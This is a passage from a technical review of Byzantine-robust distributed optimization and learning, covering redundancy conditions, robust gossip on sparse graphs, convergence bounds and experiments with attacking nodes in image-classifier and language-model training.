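| Lower bound, exact or approximate | Synchronous | f/h | 0.11 |
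| Trimmed mean, single numbers | Synchronous | f/h | 0.11 |
| MDA on a shared list (exact consensus) | Synchronous | 2f/h | 0.22 |
| MDA, repeated | Synchronous | 2f/(h − 3f) | 0.33 |
| Lower bound, waiting for h vectors | Asynchronous | 2f/h | 0.22 |
| MDA, repeated | Asynchronous | f(3h − 2f)/(h(h − 5f)) | 0.69 |
| Trimmed mean with reliable broadcast | Asynchronous | 4f/√h | 4.2 |

The example above gives both the (f/h)² × K² bound and Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound for heterogeneous data, which is of order (f/n) × ζ² for the squared gradient. The second looks much worse because ζ² measures the spread of the gradients differently. K is the largest difference between two honest gradients and stays at 1 even if only a few nodes differ from the rest, while ζ² is based on the mean squared distance from the average, which is only about 0.099 in the example. The unavoidable squared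 error of 0.012 is therefore a larger share of the mean squared distance, f/(n − 2f) or one eighth, than of K².

### When redundancy allows exact recovery

These lower bounds describe the worst case for a given K. Some sets of losses allow much better results, even when K is large. The exact honest minimum can be recovered if and only if leaving out up to f of any n − f nodes never moves their minimum. This is the redundancy condition mentioned earlier, which Nirupam Gupta and Nitin Vaidya found and call 2f-redundancy.

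In noise-free linear regression, for example, suppose every node's measurements fit the same underlying θ, and any n − 2f nodes have enough measurements to determine it. Then every such group's loss has the same minimizer, θ. The honest gradients all vanish there, even though they may differ greatly at other points.

*Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (2020) contrasts redundant losses with independent ones, where knowing some of the losses gives no information about the others. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) notes that redundancy is still required without a trusted server.

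Liu and colleagues relaxed the condition. Let ρ be the furthest that the minimum can move when up to f of any n − f nodes drop out. They call this (2f, ε)-redundancy, with ε in place of ρ. They proved that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error below ρ, and that one exists with an error of at most 2ρ:

1. The server collects every node's entire loss function.
2. For each group of n − f nodes, it finds the minimum of the group's total loss and measures how far this is from the minimum of each subgroup of n − 2f.
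3. It outputs the minimum of the group for which the largest of these distances is smallest.

The largest distance is at most ρ for the honest group, so it is also at most ρ for the chosen group. The two groups share at least n − 2f nodes. The minimum of that shared subgroup is within ρ of both the output and the honest minimum, so the output is within 2ρ of the honest minimum. With n = 100 and f = 10, the server would have to compare about 10²⁶ pairs of groups and subgroups, and Liu and colleagues say the algorithm is not very practical. Peers can run it without a server if n > 3f, but they need exact broadcast.

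With the quadratic losses from the equivalence proof, the average of a group's vectors minimizes the group's total loss. Removing f of h vectors moves that average by at most (f/h) × D, so ρ is at most f/h times the spread. This bound equals the synchronous lower bound, and 2ρ matches the guarantee for MDA on a shared list. *Asynchronous Distributed Optimization with Redundancy in Cost Functions* (2021) extends the condition to systems that also ignore up to r slow nodes, requiring groups of n − 2f − r to have nearly the same minimum as the full honest group. For quadratic losses and r = f, the minimum shifts by at most 2f/h times the spread, which equals the asynchronous lower bound.

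*A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) repeats Gupta and Vaidya's view that redundancy arises naturally in many applications, including learning. Liu and colleagues agree that it holds when all nodes draw from the same distribution, but add that this is rarely the case in practice. Both views seem right, but about different systems. Sensors that observe the same object are redundant, and an operator who owns all the data can create redundancy by giving the same examples to several nodes, but hospitals that keep their records private have neither source of redundancy.

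For practical gradient rules, the guarantees under redundancy are much weaker than 2ρ. Liu and colleagues analyse a rule that discards the f longest gradients and adds up the rest. Its guarantee requires strongly convex losses and a Byzantine share below 1/(1 + 2κ′), where κ′ is the ratio of the loss's largest to smallest curvature. With a ratio of 10, that is less than one node in 21. In their own regression test, one of six nodes was Byzantine, slightly above the 15% limit for that test's ratio of 2.8. The rule's error was still at most 0.024, compared with ρ = 0.089, against the two attacks they tried.

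Their theorem for the coordinate-wise trimmed mean requires any two honest gradients at the same point to differ by less than 1/√d of the longer one's length. If one honest gradient is zero, all the others must be zero too. This excludes honest nodes with different minima in the region searched, which are the nodes for which an approximate guarantee would be useful. The trimmed mean's error in the same test was at most 0.017, so the theorem is a poor guide to how well the rule can work.

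### Other ways to measure the error

Cambus and Melnyk question whether the error should be bounded relative to D. An honest group with one outlier has a large D, so a bound of C × D permits a large error even if the Byzantine nodes do nothing harmful. They prefer the ratio from their convex validity example, which compares the error with the radius of the ball around all possible honest averages.

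If the Byzantine nodes send nothing in a synchronous network, only one average is possible, so the radius is zero and a protocol whose error is bounded by a multiple of the radius must return the honest average exactly. But attackers can also inflate the radius. Suppose the honest vectors are within 1 of one another and ten of 100 nodes send a vector 1,000 away. The possible averages then spread over a distance of about 111, so even a protocol that keeps its error within twice the radius can be off by about 111, while repeated synchronous MDA guarantees an error of at most 0.33. Neither measure is better in general, because bounds based on the honest diameter are loose when some honest vectors are outliers, and bounds based on the radius are loose when attackers send extreme vectors.

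Under their measure, any protocol that keeps a unanimous honest input unchanged has a ratio of at least 2. Cambus and Melnyk give MDA a ratio of 3.8 in synchronous networks with n > 4f, and 10.4 in asynchronous ones with n > 7f. The proof of the 3.8 ratio sums the movements after the first round using the wrong powers of the contraction factor. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' bound for a single round repairs the proof but gives a ratio of 2h/(h − 2f), which is 2.6 for n = 100 and f = 10 and approaches 6 as n approaches 4f. For the trimmed mean with reliable broadcast, the ratio is at most of order √d in both kinds of network, so MDA keeps its advantage for large models under either measure.

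In 2025, Cambus and colleagues tried replacing the mean with the geometric median, which is less sensitive to outliers. They proved that nodes may never converge if they take the geometric median of the minimum-diameter group. A false vector shifts a mean only by its share of the total, but a single vector can move a median from one cluster to another, so two nodes can keep landing in different clusters. Their alternative picks a point from the overlap of two boxes, as Cambus and Melnyk's rule does for the mean, and converges with a ratio of at most 2√d relative to the honest geometric median.

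Their training procedure uses the log₂ k rounds of gradient agreement from El-Mhamdi and colleagues but omits the agreement on parameters. The models can therefore drift apart by the slowly growing sum derived above. This drift is probably harmless over a few thousand steps with a small learning rate, but the equivalence theorem no longer applies.

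## Networks in which nodes hear only some of the others

When every node exchanges vectors with all the others, the traffic per node grows with the network. With 1,000 nodes and a billion 32-bit parameters, each node would receive 999 vectors of 4 gigabytes, or about 4 terabytes, in a single exchange. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *GISKARD*, call this growth a fundamental bottleneck for large networks. A node with ten neighbours would receive 40 gigabytes per exchange, however large the network is. In some networks, nodes can't reach all the others anyway. For example, a sensor with a short radio range can reach only nearby sensors.

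### Mixing with neighbours

The usual replacement is gossip averaging. In each round, node i replaces its vector x_i with a weighted average of its own vector and its neighbours':

new x_i = Σ_j w_ij × x_j

*Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints* (Chen, Michelusi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common choice of weights. Two neighbours give each other the weight 1/(1 + m), where m is the larger of their neighbour counts, and each node keeps the remaining weight for itself. Both ends of a link use the same weight, so mixing leaves the average of all nodes' values unchanged.

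How fast the nodes approach that average depends on the eigenvalues of the table of weights. The largest eigenvalue is 1, and the second largest in absolute value is the contraction factor. The spectral gap, g, is 1 minus that factor. In a fully connected network, g is 1 and the nodes reach the average in one round. In a ring of 100 nodes with weights of 1/3, g is 0.0013, and shrinking the distance from the average a thousandfold takes about 5,250 rounds.

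During training, nodes do not wait to reach agreement. Each node takes a gradient step, mixes its parameters with its neighbours' once, and goes on to the next step. If each gradient step pushes the models apart by γG, mixing keeps the gap between them to at most about γG/g, so a small learning rate γ can make up for a small g. *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD* (2026) shows that without Byzantine nodes, even a ring network slows convergence only slightly if the nodes have similar data.

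### One Byzantine node among nine

In one example network, eight honest nodes sit at the corners of a cube, each linked to its three neighbours along the edges. The top four hold 0 and the bottom four hold 1. A ninth, Byzantine node is linked to all eight and sends −1 to the top nodes and 2 to the bottom ones.

Each top node receives −1, 0, 0 and 1. With f = 1, it trims the −1 and the 1 and stays at 0. Each bottom node receives 0, 1, 1 and 2, and stays at 1. The honest nodes remain split forever, although only one node in nine is Byzantine. In a fully connected network of nine nodes, the 1986 algorithm would divide the spread by 7 in every round. On the cube, the nodes would stay split without the attacker, because a top node that receives only 0, 0 and 1 also trims the 1.

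On some graphs no rule can recover the average. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) gives an example with two fully connected honest groups, A and B, joined by a single link. A Byzantine node has one link to each group and pretends to connect them to a third group.

- In one case, A and B both hold 0, and the invented group holds 1. The honest average is 0.
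- In the other, A holds 0, B holds 1, and the invented group holds 0. The honest average is 0.5.

Group A receives the same values in both cases, zeros from one linked group and ones from the other, so its output is off by at least 0.25 in one of the cases. The groups can be arbitrarily large, so the Byzantine share of the network can be arbitrarily close to zero. As He and colleagues point out, the important quantity is the weight that honest nodes give to their Byzantine neighbors. One attacker with a heavily weighted link to every node can do more damage than many attackers at the edge of the network.

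### Conditions on the graph

A graph's connectivity is the smallest number of nodes whose removal cuts it in two. In the two-group example it is 2, since removing the Byzantine node and one end of the honest link separates A from B. According to *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012), if the connectivity is at most 2f, some set of f nodes can stop the others from computing certain functions of their inputs under any protocol. With higher connectivity and n > 3f, nodes can reach agreement by relaying messages along several separate paths. But such protocols usually require every node to know the whole network, and relaying adds back much of the traffic that the sparse graph was meant to avoid.

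The cube has connectivity 3, which is enough for f = 1, and still defeats trimming. Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, found the exact condition for algorithms that relay nothing and remember only their current value. Divide the nodes in any way into four groups: F with at most f nodes, L and R with at least one each, and C with whatever is left. Then at least one of these must hold:

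- some node in L has at least f + 1 incoming links from C and R together;
- some node in R has at least f + 1 incoming links from C and L together.

To see why this is necessary, suppose both fail. Let the nodes in L hold 0, those in R hold 1 and those in C hold values in between, while the nodes in F are Byzantine and send −1 to L and 2 to R. A node in L receives at most f values above 0 and at most f below it. Either set could come entirely from Byzantine nodes, and the node has to stay within the honest range in both cases, so its value must remain 0. Nodes in R are stuck at 1 for the same reason. It follows that n must be more than 3f and that every node needs at least 2f + 1 incoming links.

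The cube fails the test when L is the top face and R is the bottom face, because each node has only one link to the other face and needs two. A sparse graph that does pass for f = 1, whichever node is in F, has five nodes in a circle, each sending to the next three. Each node hears all the others except the one right after it.

1. If L or R is a single node, it hears at least two of the three others outside F.
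2. Otherwise L and R have two nodes each. The node just before F in the circle misses only F, so it hears both nodes of the opposite pair.

Leaving F empty only adds links, so the graph passes.

Where the condition holds, nodes can converge by trimming the values they receive and averaging the rest with their own. The proof splits the honest nodes into two groups at the middle of their range and shows that one group must gradually pull in the other. If this takes l rounds, the spread falls to at most 1 − α^l/2 of its earlier size, where α is the smallest weight that any node uses. For the five-node circle, α is 1/2 and l is at most 3, so the spread is guaranteed to fall to at most 15/16 of its size every three rounds. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction could take 324 rounds, compared with 7 for the 1986 algorithm when all five nodes are fully connected. With 100 nodes, f = 10 and 21 incoming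 links each, the guaranteed factor can be as weak as 1 − 2⁻⁹⁰. Real convergence may be far faster than the proof guarantees.

In a second part published the same month, Vaidya and colleagues restated the condition in a form that is easier to picture. If the Byzantine nodes are removed and every honest node ignores up to f more of its incoming links, some node's value must still be able to reach all the others, directly or through intermediate nodes, whichever links are ignored. In an asynchronous network, the original condition requires 2f + 1 links instead of f + 1, so n must be greater than 5f, as in the 1986 asynchronous algorithm.

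A related condition, r-robustness, comes from LeBlanc and colleagues' 2013 work on trimming. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside that group. Under their W-MSR rule, a node discards up to f of the values above its own and up to f of those below. The rule converges on every (2f + 1)-robust graph as long as no honest node has more than f Byzantine neighbours, even if the whole network contains many more than f Byzantine nodes. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) notes that the rule fails on some 2f-robust graphs.

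A (2f + 1)-robust graph satisfies Vaidya and colleagues' condition, since at most f of the 2f + 1 outside neighbours can be in F. The five-node circle, numbered 0 to 4, shows that the reverse is not true. When it is split into the groups {0, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, no node hears more than two nodes outside its own group, so the graph isn't 3-robust, although it satisfies their condition for f = 1.

Neither condition is easy to check on a large network. Testing every division of the nodes takes exponential time, and *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) reports that verifying a version of r-robustness is coNP-complete, so probably no efficient method exists. Designers can instead build a graph that is known to pass. One of Vaidya and colleagues' examples has 2f + 1 hubs, linked to one another and to every other node. With n = 100 and f = 10, it uses 1,869 links instead of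 the 4,950 in a complete graph, but each of the 21 hubs still exchanges vectors with every other node.

### Clipped gossip

Trimming tends to discard honest outliers, which does more harm on a sparse graph. If two groups of honest nodes have different data and few links between them, a node that trims the one value it receives from the other group learns nothing from that group, even if there is no attacker.

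The clipped gossip rule of He and colleagues uses every neighbour's vector but limits how far each one can move the node. Node i computes the difference x_j − x_i for each neighbour j, shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ, and moves by the weighted sum of the results. Suppose a node holds 10, its neighbours send 11, 13 and 1000, all weights are 1/4, and τ is 3. The differences are 1, 3 and 990, clipped to 1, 3 and 3, so the node moves to 11.75. Plain gossip would have moved it to 258.5. With clipping, each neighbour can move the node by at most 0.75, whatever value it sends.

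Let w be the largest total weight that Byzantine neighbours have at any honest node, and let g be the spectral gap of the network of honest nodes. With a suitable τ, one round multiplies the honest nodes' root-mean-square distance from their previous average by at most

1 − g + c√w,

where c is a constant, and moves their average by at most c√w times that distance. Mixing pulls the nodes together at rate g while the attackers push back at rate c√w, so the guarantee holds only if w is at most of order g². In one of the two-group networks that He and colleagues tested, g was 0.0154, so g² was about 0.0002. Adding a single random link between the groups raised g to 0.0286 and g² by a factor of 3.4. They recommend adding such links wherever possible.

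A suitable τ is hard to choose because its formula uses only the distances to honest neighbours, and a node doesn't know which neighbours are honest. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) objects that this breaks the basic assumption of the problem. In their experiments, He and colleagues set τ from the distances to the closest neighbours, which worked well but has no proof.

### How many Byzantine neighbours a graph can bear

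Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, found a radius that nodes can compute and a limit that comes close to what any rule can achieve. With equal weights on all links, let b be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest node has. Give the honest nodes any values that are not all equal, and form the ratio

(sum over honest links of the squared difference between the two ends) / (sum over honest nodes of the squared distance from the average).

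The smallest possible ratio, μ₂, is the algebraic connectivity of the honest graph. A small μ₂ means two parts of the graph can hold different values with few links between them to reduce the difference. The largest possible ratio is μ_max. If every link has weight 1/μ_max, the spectral gap g is μ₂/μ_max.

The smallest ratio for the cube is 2, which occurs when the top nodes hold 0 and the bottom nodes hold 1. With the ninth node attached, b is 1. A top node then receives 1 from one neighbour and −1 from another, and one of these values is false. The honest average is 0.5 if the 1 is true and −0.5 if the −1 is true, so moving the top node's value towards one average moves it away from the other.

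Here μ₂ equals 2b, and Gaucher and colleagues proved that this is the limit in general. If μ₂ can be as low as 2b, every algorithm has some graph on which it fails to bring the honest nodes closer, in mean square, to their original average. In a fully connected network μ₂ is the number of honest nodes h, so the condition μ₂ > 2b becomes h > 2f, or n > 3f. The dimension doesn't appear because the nodes only have to get closer to the average and needn't stay in the convex hull. A particular graph below the limit may still work, but no proof based on μ₂ and b alone can show it.

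Their practical rule sets the clipping radius to the 2b-th largest difference between a node and its neighbours. In the example with 11, 13 and 1000 and b = 1, this is the second-largest difference, 3. The rule works if μ₂ > 4b, which means n > 5f in a fully connected network. A radius based on knowing the honest nodes would lower the threshold to 2b, but it is not known whether a practical rule can do the same. Earlier guarantees were much weaker. One by Wu and colleagues required μ₂ ≥ 8b√h, which allows one Byzantine node for 90 fully connected honest nodes, while the new rule allows 22.

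The figures in the table follow from these two conditions. Those for random neighbours use the standard estimate for large random graphs.

| Honest graph | μ₂ | Spectral gap μ₂/μ_max | Largest b with μ₂ > 2b | Largest b with μ₂ > 4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nodes, fully connected | 90 | 1 | 44 | 22 |
| 20 random neighbours per node | 11.3 | 0.39 | 5 | 2 |
| Cube | 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring of 100 nodes | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

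The number of tolerable faults depends on the algebraic connectivity, and the spectral gap determines the speed and the error. The attackers use up a fraction s = 4b/μ₂ of the practical limit. One round multiplies the honest nodes' mean squared distance from their average by at most 1 − g(1 − s). It can also move the average by up to √(gs) times the root-mean-square distance, and these movements add up over rounds. With 20 random neighbours and b = 1, the total can reach about 2.7 times the initial distance. The guarantee is then weaker than if the nodes had kept their own vectors, as with averaging agreement when C is above 1.

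### Training rates and the error floor

Both papers combine their rules with stochastic gradient descent and have each node average its gradients over time (momentum) to reduce noise. As before, σ² bounds the noise in a gradient, and ζ² bounds the mean squared distance of the honest gradients from their average.

He and colleagues show that the squared gradient of the honest nodes' average loss falls to a floor of order wζ²/g². The number of steps needed to get within a of this floor is, for small a, of order

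(σ²/a²) × (1/n + w).

The graph affects only the smaller terms left out here, so in the long run a sparse network reduces accuracy more than speed. In a fully connected network, the floor is of the same order as the minimum for any algorithm, even with a trusted server. At g = 0.0154 it is about 4,200 times higher for the same w. The term 1/n + w also limits the benefit of adding nodes. If Byzantine neighbours have a tenth of the weight, going from 100 nodes to 1,000 hardly speeds up training.

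Gaucher and colleagues' bounds need no knowledge of who is honest. With one mixing round per training step, the average squared gradient over T steps is of order

βσ/(g(1 − s)√T) + ζ²/(g²(1 − s)²),

where β is the smoothness constant. The second term is the floor, and it barely shrinks when there are fewer attackers. Ordinary gossip training without attackers has no such floor, so the bound is probably loose. With roughly 1/(g(1 − s)) mixing rounds per step, the floor drops to order sζ²/g for s well below 1, at the price of more traffic.

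In both analyses, the mean squared distance between the honest nodes' models shrinks like 1/T, because longer runs use smaller learning rates. The nodes end up close together without ever running an agreement protocol to bring their models within a chosen ε.

Later work tries to avoid the dependence on a fixed graph. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) criticises the sparse methods for needing a highly connected network, and instead has each node pull models from randomly chosen peers. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) tries to identify the Byzantine nodes statistically, aiming to remove the error rather than bound it.

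Touat and colleagues' protocol, GISKARD, replaces gossip with a tree of small committees, whose size grows with log n. The committees find an approximate median of each coordinate by binary search, counting how many nodes' values lie at or below a trial value without revealing the values themselves. GISKARD tolerates f < n/4. In tests with up to a million participants, its busiest node sent close to a thousand times less data than under the nearest competitor. The tree depends on a form of exact consensus, because the nodes must agree during setup on a short random string that assigns them to committees. They reuse this string from then on, which is safe only if the attacker chooses its nodes before the protocol starts. Otherwise, it could take over a committee after seeing who is in it.

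### Links that change every round

Drones and phones move, so their links may differ from one round to the next. Aab and colleagues studied changing links in October 2026, but their model has no Byzantine nodes, so their results do not show how well a network resists attack.

An adversary picks the links in each round, but any two nodes must hear at least one node in common, counting themselves. Such a network is called non-split. Each node moves to the centre of the smallest ball around the vectors it has received. This is BallMidpoint without the safe area, which is unnecessary when every vector is honest. The radius of the ball around all the vectors then shrinks in each round by a factor of at most

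√(2d/(3d + 1)),

which rises towards √(2/3), or about 0.816, as d grows. A thousandfold reduction takes at most 35 rounds in any dimension. The best earlier factor that did not worsen with the dimension was MidExtremes' 0.935, which takes 104.

The factor is worse than the 0.707 that BallMidpoint achieves with full exchange because the nodes' lists overlap only in pairs and may have no point common to all of them. The proof makes up for this by enlarging the balls. Let C and r be the centre and radius of the ball around all the vectors, and m and ρ those of the ball around one node's list.

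1. Every two nodes' balls intersect, so enlarging all of them by at most √2 gives them a common point q. Hence ‖m − q‖² ≤ 2ρ².
2. As in the proof for full exchange, ‖m − C‖² ≤ r² − ρ².
3. Adding a third of the first inequality to two thirds of the second cancels ρ and leaves (2/3)r². So m lies within √(2/3) × r of the point a third of the way from C to q, which is the same for every node.

The lower bounds apply to algorithms that are deterministic, memoryless (a node keeps only its current vector), anonymous (messages don't identify their senders) and coordinate-free (moving, rotating or rescaling all the inputs does the same to the outputs). For example, six nodes may start at the corners of a regular hexagon in the plane, with a seventh at its centre. Each corner node hears itself, the next corner and the centre, which form an equilateral triangle. By symmetry, an algorithm in this class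 can only move the corner node to the middle of that triangle. The six nodes then form a hexagon 0.577 times the size, and the adversary can repeat the pattern forever.

In eight dimensions, a highly symmetric set of 240 points replaces the hexagon and shrinks by a factor of exactly 2/3 per round, so no algorithm in the class can guarantee a contraction factor below 2/3 for d ≥ 8 and n ≥ 241. Aab and colleagues found this construction with a large language model, starting from their hexagon. For a single round, they prove a bound that tends to √(2/3), so BallMidpoint is close to the best possible for one round in high dimensions. Over many rounds, the best factor is between 0.667 and 0.816. An algorithm that remembers earlier rounds or knows who sent each vector might achieve a factor below 0.667.

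Convergence is much slower if the adversary only has to let information from one node reach all the others, perhaps through intermediate nodes. It can take up to n − 1 such rounds to give the same overlap as one non-split round. Even when each node holds a single number, the factor per round can be no better than the (n − 2)-th root of 1/2. For 100 nodes this is 0.993, and at that factor a thousandfold reduction takes 977 rounds.

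## Measured slowdown and accuracy in training experiments

Bounds on rounds and messages do not show how much training slows, because each step also includes computing gradients. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured the slowdown for their two averaging agreement protocols, MDA and trimmed mean with reliable broadcast. They trained image classifiers on machines in a single cluster and counted how many updates the fastest machine completed per second. In their baseline, all nodes exchanged updates and took the plain average.

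### The cost of agreement among ten nodes

The throughput test used ten nodes and f = 1. On ResNets (image-recognition networks, here with up to about 23 million parameters), the MDA variant for identically distributed data, which has one agreement per step, slowed training by a factor of at most 1.7. For the variant that also agrees on gradients, El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the slowdown as "almost the triple", which could mean nearly three times the baseline's time per update or nearly three times the 1.7, about five. Trimmed mean with reliable broadcast slowed training by somewhat more than a factor of ten, and its variant for heterogeneous data was half as fast as its other variant.

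The factor of ten roughly matches the increase in messages. Ten nodes send 90 vectors in a plain exchange. In a reliable broadcast, every node also echoes each of the ten vectors to the nine others, which adds 900 messages. If each echo carries the whole vector, traffic grows about elevenfold, not counting any further steps.

The measured slowdown for MDA on heterogeneous data is smaller than expected from the algorithm. With n = 10 and f = 1, one round of MDA halves the spread, so at step 1,000 the nodes need ten rounds for the gradients and one for the parameters, while the baseline needs one exchange. The test may have covered only early steps or used fewer rounds than the theory requires, or computing gradients may have taken up much of each step. In the first two cases, a long training run would be slower than expected from the measurement.

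Small models slowed down more. Networks with a few thousand parameters barely used the cluster's links in the baseline, so the additional rounds made a large relative difference. The ResNets already filled the links with plain averaging, so the time per update rose only in proportion to the extra traffic. The slowdown factors therefore depend on the hardware, which here included two 10-gigabit connections per machine.

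El-Mhamdi and colleagues also compared accuracy, using seven nodes, the fewest with which MDA can tolerate one fault. The nodes trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Per pass over the data, both protocols learned about as fast as plain averaging, and the variants with one agreement per step did better than those with two. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe no attack in these tests, so the results show how the protocols affect learning but not how well they protect against faults. They also call their evaluation far from exhaustive and their code unoptimised.

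### One or two attackers among ten nodes

In 2025, Cambus and colleagues tested a sign-flipping attack on ten nodes training a small three-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One or two of the nodes computed their gradients as usual, then reversed the sign before sending them to everyone. At step k, the nodes ran about log k rounds of agreement, applying the same rule in each. The paper's introduction also mentions tests with crashed nodes, but the results cover only sign flips.

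The experiments varied how much the nodes' data differed. With mildly uneven data, each digit's images were spread equally over the ten nodes, except that one node had 5% of them and another had 15%. With extremely uneven data, each node had images of at most two of the ten digits.

The table compares four rules. Two start from the minimum-diameter group. MDA takes the group's mean, and the second rule takes its geometric median. The other two use the overlapping boxes described earlier, one for the mean and one for the geometric median. In the runs with a server, the server applies the rule once per step, and all nodes use the same result.

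| Setting | MDA | Geometric median of the minimum-diameter group | Box rule for the mean | Box rule for the geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server, f = 1, mildly uneven data | Over 91% | Over 91% | Over 91% | Over 91% |
| Server, f = 2, extremely uneven data | No convergence | Highest accuracy, but unstable | 57% | 57% |
| No server, f = 1, mildly uneven data | No convergence | 77.8% | No convergence | 78.8% |
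| No server, f = 2, mildly uneven data | No convergence | 65%, unstable | No convergence | 62% |

Both the mean and the median rules failed with extremely uneven data and no server. At best, therefore, the box rule for the geometric median exceeds 78% accuracy only with one attacker and fairly even data, although the paper's introduction claims it does so in all settings.

Cambus and colleagues also tested Krum, an older rule, with a server. Krum outputs the received vector with the smallest total distance to its n − f − 1 nearest neighbours. With two attackers and extremely uneven data, it reached 30% accuracy, and a version that averages the three vectors with the smallest totals reached 39%. If each node has data for only two digits, one node's gradient, or even the average of three, represents all ten digits poorly. On CIFAR-10 with a larger network and a server, the gap was smaller.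 The four rules in the table scored between 67% and 70%, Krum 55% and its averaging version 64%.

MDA reached over 91% accuracy with a server and failed without one, on similar data and under the same attack. This is weak evidence that approximate agreement is not good enough for training, because the attackers send the same vector to every node, which gives the nodes little to disagree about. If all messages arrive, every honest node holds the same list after the first exchange and computes the same aggregate, so further rounds change nothing.

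Something else must have caused the failure, possibly that the models started from different random parameters. Cambus and colleagues write that each node creates its own model at the start, whereas El-Mhamdi and colleagues require a shared seed. If the starting parameters differed and the nodes never agreed on parameters, nothing would make the models more similar, and the nodes would be averaging gradients from different models. This could explain why some local models had learned well after 100 steps and others had not. Giving all nodes the same starting parameters, or adding one round of agreement on parameters per step, would test this explanation.

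### Why the geometric median may never converge

Models trained fairly well in these tests with the geometric median of the minimum-diameter group, even though Cambus and colleagues proved that nodes using it may never agree. Their proof relies on attackers that treat honest nodes differently from one another.

In an example with n = 10 nodes, of which f = 2 are Byzantine, four honest nodes hold 0 and four hold 1. One Byzantine node sends 0 only to the nodes holding 0, and the other sends 1 only to the nodes holding 1.

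1. A node holding 0 receives nine values, five 0s and four 1s. It has to choose eight of them with the smallest diameter.
2. Every group of eight contains both a 0 and a 1, so all the groups have diameter 1 and the node may choose any of them.
3. If it drops a 1, it keeps five 0s and three 1s. Their median is 0, so the node does not move.
4. By the same reasoning, a node holding 1 can stay at 1. The attackers repeat this in every round.

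MDA would have moved the nodes to 3/8 and 5/8.

The example depends on how nodes break ties, but in a larger network almost any choice gives the same result. With n = 100 and f = 32, a node holding 0 can receive 50 zeros and 34 ones, and it must drop 16 of these 84 values. The median of the remaining values is 0 unless all 16 dropped values are zeros.

Cambus and colleagues infer from the successful training runs that failure to agree within a step hardly affects the model. However, the experiment does not establish this, because sign flips sent equally to all nodes never produce the split in the proof. The researchers suggest testing attackers that use information from several rounds. They also did not vary the number of agreement rounds per step, which would show how small ε has to be for training to work.

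### Attacks on language models

Experiments with larger models and more attackers tend to rely on trusted machines. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained language models split by layers across nodes. Each node computes a few layers and passes its output, called activations, to a node with the next layers. Gradients travel back the same way. The next node uses a false vector directly in its computation, so robust averaging at the end of the step comes too late to remove it.

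The method places trusted verifiers between the layers. A verifier keeps a running average of the vectors sent by the nodes at one stage and flags any that differ too much from it. A node is banned after five violations or a single extreme one. The nodes do not need to agree on which of them are malicious, because the verifier decides.

In the main test, 128 nodes trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters for 5,000 steps. A quarter of the nodes at each stage were malicious, but only a quarter of those were active at a time. All nodes behaved honestly for the first 1,000 steps. The table shows the final loss for some of the attacks.

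| Attack | Loss without verifiers | Loss with verifiers | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.82 | – |
| Send zeros instead of activations | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Send gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of gradients | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
| Flip 1% of gradient signs at random | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

The verifiers did not detect the same kind of attack that Cambus and colleagues used, probably because these gradients average close to zero, so a gradient and its reverse are about equally far from the running average. The attack made the model slightly worse. Its loss was 3.99 instead of 3.82, which means it gives the correct next word fragment about 16% less probability on average.

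Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that undetected attacks can move the final model away from a flat point of the loss only in proportion to the detection threshold. The proof assumes a fixed threshold and an honest majority at every stage, while the experiments adjust the threshold as they run. The proof also assumes that nodes with the same layers behave honestly when they average their parameter gradients, the step that Byzantine agreement would protect. Replacing that average with Krum made no significant difference to convergence.

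Detection was less reliable in larger tests. With 4 billion parameters, 176 nodes and a mixture of attacks on activations, the verifiers caught 69% of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. In a test with 1.2 billion parameters and delayed activations, they caught every attacker, but five out of eight nodes they flagged were honest. When an attacker knew the method and imitated the running average, the verifiers caught it every time. This is stronger evidence than a test with attacks designed for other systems, but it covers only one way an attacker could adapt to the method.

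### Runs that anyone can join

Operators of open training runs cannot control who attacks them. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1.2-billion-parameter language model that anyone could help train for payment. In each round, participants upload compressed updates to cloud storage, and validators test a few of these updates on small samples of data to see whether they lower the loss. The system averages the updates from the 15 participants with the best records, giving each equal weight.

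Each participant must also train on data assigned to it. If its update lowers the loss no more on that data than on random data, the participant probably copied someone else's work. This check is meant to stop participants from being paid for work they haven't done, but it also makes the mimic attack harder.

Before averaging, the software scales all updates to the same length. Replacing one of 15 honest updates with a false one can then move the average by at most 2/15 of that length. The last step keeps only the sign of each coordinate, which limits the size of the overall update but can magnify a small shift where the honest updates nearly cancel. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may miss some malicious behaviour and that a bad update can enter the average before its sender's rank falls. They avoided more elaborate Byzantine-tolerant methods because many of these add significant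 overhead or slow convergence.

All participants download the same updates and apply the same calculation, so honest participants' models stay identical. An earlier version let the models differ slightly, but the developers dropped it because they could not tell whether a difference in loss came from a participant's update or from the gap between its model and the validator's. Analyses of approximate agreement usually leave out this problem.

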